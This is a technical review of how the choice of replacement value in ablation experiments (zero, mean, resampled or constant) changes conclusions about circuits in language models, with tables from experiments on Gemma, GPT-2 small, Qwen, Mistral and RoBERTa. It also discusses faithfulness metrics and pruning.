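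Mueller and colleagues note that this test favours counterfactual values, because they also used those values to evaluate the circuits. They ran another test on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. The AUROC for identifying the circuit's connections was 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with counterfactual values. Counterfactual values no longer had an advantage, but optimal constants still did no better than means. Mueller and colleagues fitted their constants to the task's correct answers and estimated the effect of each ablation from gradients, so a full implementation of Li and Janson's method might perform better.

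## When does the choice of replacement change the conclusion, and when is zero the right choice?

Zero-ablation and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same attention head. In a small experiment from May 2026 on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, zeroing the output of one head in layer 12 cut the activity of an internal feature by 57%, while replacing that output with its mean raised the activity by 7%.

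The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few of many learned directions, called features. The experimenter trained it on the residual stream at layer 12 and picked the feature that responded most strongly when a word appeared for the second time. To find which head drives this feature, the experimenter ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 prompts with a repeated word.

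| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature with zero | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature when heads are replaced with zeros, but no head does when they are replaced with their means. The difference could arise because head 3's output is constant. Suppose the feature averages 7, and head 3 supplies 4 of that on every prompt. Zeroing the head lowers the average to 3, a fall of 57%, while replacing its output with the mean leaves the average at 7.

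But the mean result doesn't rule out that head 3 supplies information about repetition. The experimenter averaged over the same prompts, all of which repeat a word, so the replacement would also keep a signal that the head adds only when a word is repeated. A mean over text without repetitions would separate the two explanations. If the feature still fell by about half with that replacement, the head would be supplying information about repetition.

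The experiment covers one model and one layer, takes its effect sizes from a single run, and doesn't include resample ablation. Resampling from the same prompts might have been inconclusive anyway, because the replacements would also contain the repetition signal. For a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, zeroing head 6 and replacing it with its mean each caused a drop of about 30%, so the choice of replacement doesn't always matter.

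### Zero can make a circuit look better than it is

Zeroing may have exaggerated a head's importance in the Gemma experiment. It can also exaggerate how well a circuit works in a sufficiency test, which keeps the circuit and replaces everything else.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested the same circuits for necessity and sufficiency with three replacement values. The model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its 46,080 components were single neurons and single numbers in the attention heads' outputs. Oskin replaced values only at the position where the model makes its prediction.

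| Replacement | Circuit replaced: prediction changes | Everything else replaced: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled value | 75% | 3% |

Replacing the circuit gave similar results with all three replacement values. Replacing almost everything else preserved between 3% and 33% of predictions, depending on the value.

Oskin attributes the high figure for zero-ablation to components that push against the predicted token. In this model, their combined effect on the token's logit is typically about 20 times the net effect of all components. For example, if a circuit adds 10 to the logit while the other components add 95 and subtract 100, the net effect is 5. Zeroing everything outside the circuit leaves 10, so the circuit alone seems to support the token twice as strongly as the whole model does.

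The embedding alone can also be enough to produce the model's usual prediction. When Oskin zeroed every component at the position, the model still gave that prediction in 12% of cases, so those predictions can't be attributed to any circuit.

The 3% may be too low, though, because resampled components supply false information. The 30-point gap therefore combines two errors, the missing opposition under zero-ablation and the spoofing under resampling, and we can't tell from this experiment how large each one is.

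Oskin still used zero as the replacement for one of the paper's main results, that eight components are typically enough to reproduce a prediction. This result has better support than the 33% in the table because Oskin excluded predictions that the embedding makes alone. For the 115 predictions where the search succeeded, eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors reproduced it 7% of the time.

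Oskin also repeated a version of the search that replaced the removed components with a linear estimate of what each layer normally adds, given the stream it receives, instead of with zeros. The median circuit had 18 components with this estimate and 16 with zeros. The estimate still passes on information about the text, and on a quarter of predictions it gave the right token without any circuit, so Oskin excluded those predictions too. This check makes it unlikely that the circuits are small only because the rest of the position was set to zero.

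This doesn't show that the intact model relies on those particular eight components. The search was given the answer it had to preserve, and when Oskin started it from random components, it usually found a different set that also worked. Only about 31% of the components in the two sets combined appeared in both.

### Circuit scores depend on the whole procedure

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how researchers test it. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies it reviewed used the same procedure.

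Its main example is the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had tested with mean ablation. They reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The 2024 researchers changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised the score. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%.
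- Resampling gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit is supposed to work, lowered the score.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real circuit, the researchers found that the second method gave higher scores, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent.

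These comparisons didn't include zero, but they show that a circuit's score still depends on the method when researchers use a better replacement value than zero. A score of 87% means little unless the researchers also report how they obtained it.

The paper did consider zero-ablation in two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, where the correct algorithm is known. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuits as the connections needed under zero-ablation, then tested three automatic search methods that used resampling or approximated it. All three seemed to miss parts of the circuits. When the 2024 researchers adapted the methods to work on connections and defined the correct circuits by resampling too, all three recovered them perfectly. The methods had looked worse than they were because they were judged against circuits defined with a different replacement.

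### When the replacements agree

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) found more agreement between replacements when they ablated one attention module or MLP block at a time in GPT-2 small. They used factual prompts and replaced the component's output only at the last token, with zero, the mean, or the component's output from another factual prompt.

They measured how much each change moved the margin, which is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Their score is the average squared shift in the margin, divided by twice the margin's variance across prompts. The MLP block in layer 0 ranked first with all three replacements. The table also gives the scores for the attention module in layer 9, which helps the model retrieve facts about a subject.

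| Component | Zero | Mean | Swapped output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block in layer 0 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.170 |
| Attention module in layer 9 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.038 |

But the agreement depends on how components are scored. When Guo and colleagues ranked components by the average drop in margin after zeroing, the same MLP block came only ninth of 24. Large effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If an ablation raises the margin by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average drop is 0, but the average squared change is 4.

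In Guo and colleagues' own results, zero also moved the margin less than the mean did for both components, although they describe mean ablation as the gentler method. This would be impossible in the linear case. The difference is clearest for the attention module, where the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.022 to 0.033, well above the 0.009 for zero. One possible reason is that an average over many facts still pushes the model toward some kind of answer, which may be the wrong kind for a particular prompt.

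Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) also got mixed results in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, where they replaced large random selections of the individual numbers in attention heads' outputs. They compared zero, the mean, values from random inputs, and what they call the peak, which is the value a number takes most often. If a number is usually 0 but occasionally 10, its mean might be 1 while its peak is 0. The table gives the models' accuracy at predicting tokens or, for the vision transformer, naming objects.

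| Model and share replaced | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 26.1% |
| Vision transformer, 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |

No single replacement did the least damage in every model. The peak did best in Mistral, the differences between peak, mean and zero were within the noise in the vision transformer, and zero kept the highest accuracy in RoBERTa once 90% of the activations had been replaced.

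Pochinkov and colleagues think zero did so well because most of the activations they examined vary roughly symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide. A minority have a different centre or two separate peaks, and for those the choice of replacement matters more. The replacements in the last column came from random tokens or random pixels instead of normal text or images, so the poor results there aren't evidence against ordinary resampling.

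The experiment measures general damage from replacing random parts of a model. It doesn't test whether the choice of replacement changes which part looks important, which was the problem in Gemma.

### Switching heads off during open-ended reasoning

Park and colleagues argue for zeroing attention heads in reasoning models because a good replacement value can be hard to find for long mathematical solutions. Their prompts differ in length and meaning, and two solutions may be at different stages at the same token position, with one still restating the problem and the other checking its answer. Averaging activations across them may produce a value that suits neither solution.

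Zero avoids this difficulty because it requires no reference texts. It also can't preserve information that all the prompts share. Park and colleagues want to know what happens when a group of heads is completely turned off. They say in their appendix that a large drop is evidence only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

The intervention answers that question exactly, but their results show that it may establish little else. They zeroed between five and ten heads at a time in two Qwen models trained on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning heads appeared in the model's circuits only after this training, and the base-model heads only before it. A third group came from circuits for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions.

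| Heads zeroed | 1.5B model, AIME 2024 | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME 2024 | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Base-model heads | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| TriviaQA heads | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, zeroing the TriviaQA heads reduced every score to zero, including two not in the table. This probably reflects a general breakdown, so the model's failure at mathematics isn't evidence that it solves equations by recalling trivia. Reading the generated text would help to confirm the breakdown.

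The evidence for the reasoning heads is weak. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. On AMC, zeroing the base-model heads did more harm than zeroing the reasoning heads. In the larger model, AIME scores rose whichever group was zeroed. Park and colleagues nevertheless treat a change in performance after zeroing as strong evidence that the new heads are a critical part of the model's reasoning circuit. They say this in their main text, and it is a stronger claim than their appendix makes.

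In a pilot on the smaller model, mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups of heads. Replacing either five reasoning heads or five base-model heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%. The paper counts this against mean ablation, but the two groups may matter about equally for AMC, and producing a larger difference wouldn't by itself make another method better.

Zero can still be compared with another replacement even without a perfect reference set. An average over the model's solutions to other problems would delete the same information as zero. If the smaller model could still solve problems with such averages in place of its TriviaQA heads' outputs, the collapse under zero would be due to spoofing. If it failed again, the case that it needs information from those heads would be stronger, although an unsuitable average can also disrupt the model.

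### Pruning a model

Engineers prune a model by deleting parts of it to make it smaller or faster. Deleting a component has the same effect as zeroing it, so zero-ablation measures the performance of the pruned model before any retraining. The pruned model runs with the same zero, so it doesn't matter that the zero is off-distribution.

The same reasoning applies to switching heads off permanently. Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads in Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. Without written reasoning, zeroing the heads raised the model's score from 30.0% to 36.6% on AIME 2024 but lowered it from 67.4% to 61.4% on AMC. An engineer can use these figures directly without knowing what the heads do, but they only cover single attempts. Given many attempts at each AIME problem, the intact model was slightly more likely to solve it at least once.

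Zero-ablation measures the effect of deleting a module only if it zeroes the module wherever deletion would remove it, which is at every token. Guo and colleagues kept eight of GPT-2 small's 24 attention modules and MLP blocks and zeroed the other 16 at the last token. The model chose the right answer over the wrong one in 81.6% of cases, compared with 91.2% when intact. They treat this as equivalent to pruning and calculate that it would save 43.6% of the model's parameters.

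But they zeroed the 16 components only at the last token. At earlier tokens, every component ran normally, and the attention modules they kept could use the results. Deleting the weights would remove the 16 components at every token, so the pruned model could do much worse than 81.6%.

Zeroing components individually is also a poor way to decide which few to keep, because a component can be necessary in the intact model but of little use without the others. Guo and colleagues kept the two components that lowered the margin most when zeroed individually, and zeroed the other 22 at the last token. Accuracy was 57.4%, slightly below the 59.5% average for random pairs. Keeping the two components that scored highest in the swapping test gave 70.0%.

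Even in pruning, zero is only one option. In Mistral, replacing half of the attention activations with their peak values preserved about 3 percentage points more accuracy than zeroing them. An engineer could store these constants as a fixed bias. Zero-ablation therefore measures the effect of deleting a component with no replacement, and a slightly larger model that keeps the constants might do better.

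### Rebuilding a behaviour from scratch

Another defence of zero is that it suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Replacing activations with their mean can give a circuit unnoticed help by supplying information that all the test prompts share. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit has to provide that information itself.

Zeroing has an advantage in the compiled transformer that calculates the proportion of characters that are "x", because it reveals the need for positional information, which resampling from the same position misses.

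*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* applies the same reasoning to the indirect object task. It recommends zero-ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for deciding that the next word is a name, and mean-ablation if the circuit only has to choose between names. The two scores measure different things because the first circuit has to do more of the task.

However, zero-ablation also forces the circuit to include components that supply only a constant, which someone rebuilding the behaviour could store as a bias. A circuit found with zeros can therefore be much larger than a rebuilt version needs to be. García-Carrasco and colleagues' acronym model needed only two attention heads when mean activations replaced the others, although those means may have contained some information about the task.

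The absence of components that push against the answer, a problem in Oskin's experiment, matters less for a rebuilt circuit, which would run without them anyway. Success with everything else set to zero would show that the isolated circuit can produce the answer, but not that it does so in the full model.

Oskin's eight-component sets don't rebuild a behaviour in this sense, because each was found for a single prediction and works at one position while the complete model processes the rest of the text. When Oskin kept only one of these sets at a position in another text, where the intact model predicts a different token, the model produced neither that token nor the original one in 89% of cases. To support the claim that a circuit rebuilds a behaviour, researchers would have to zero everything outside it at every position and test the same circuit on many inputs.

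### When zero is the usual value

Zero is easiest to defend when the component is often zero anyway. In the sparse autoencoder from the Gemma experiment, at most 100 of the 16,384 features are active at each token. An average feature is therefore zero on about 99.4% of tokens, and setting it to zero gives it the value it has when whatever it detects is absent. The combination of that zero with the other active features may still be unusual. Zero is harder to defend for a head that always adds a large constant, because its output is normally far from zero.

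The experimenter removed the 50 features that responded most strongly to repeated words, and accuracy at predicting the next word in the pattern fell by 10.1 percentage points, from about 58%. Removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. That control is weaker than it seems, because on average only about 0.3 of 50 random features would be active at any token, so removing them changes almost nothing. A matched control would use 50 features that are just as active on the same prompts but respond to something other than repetition.
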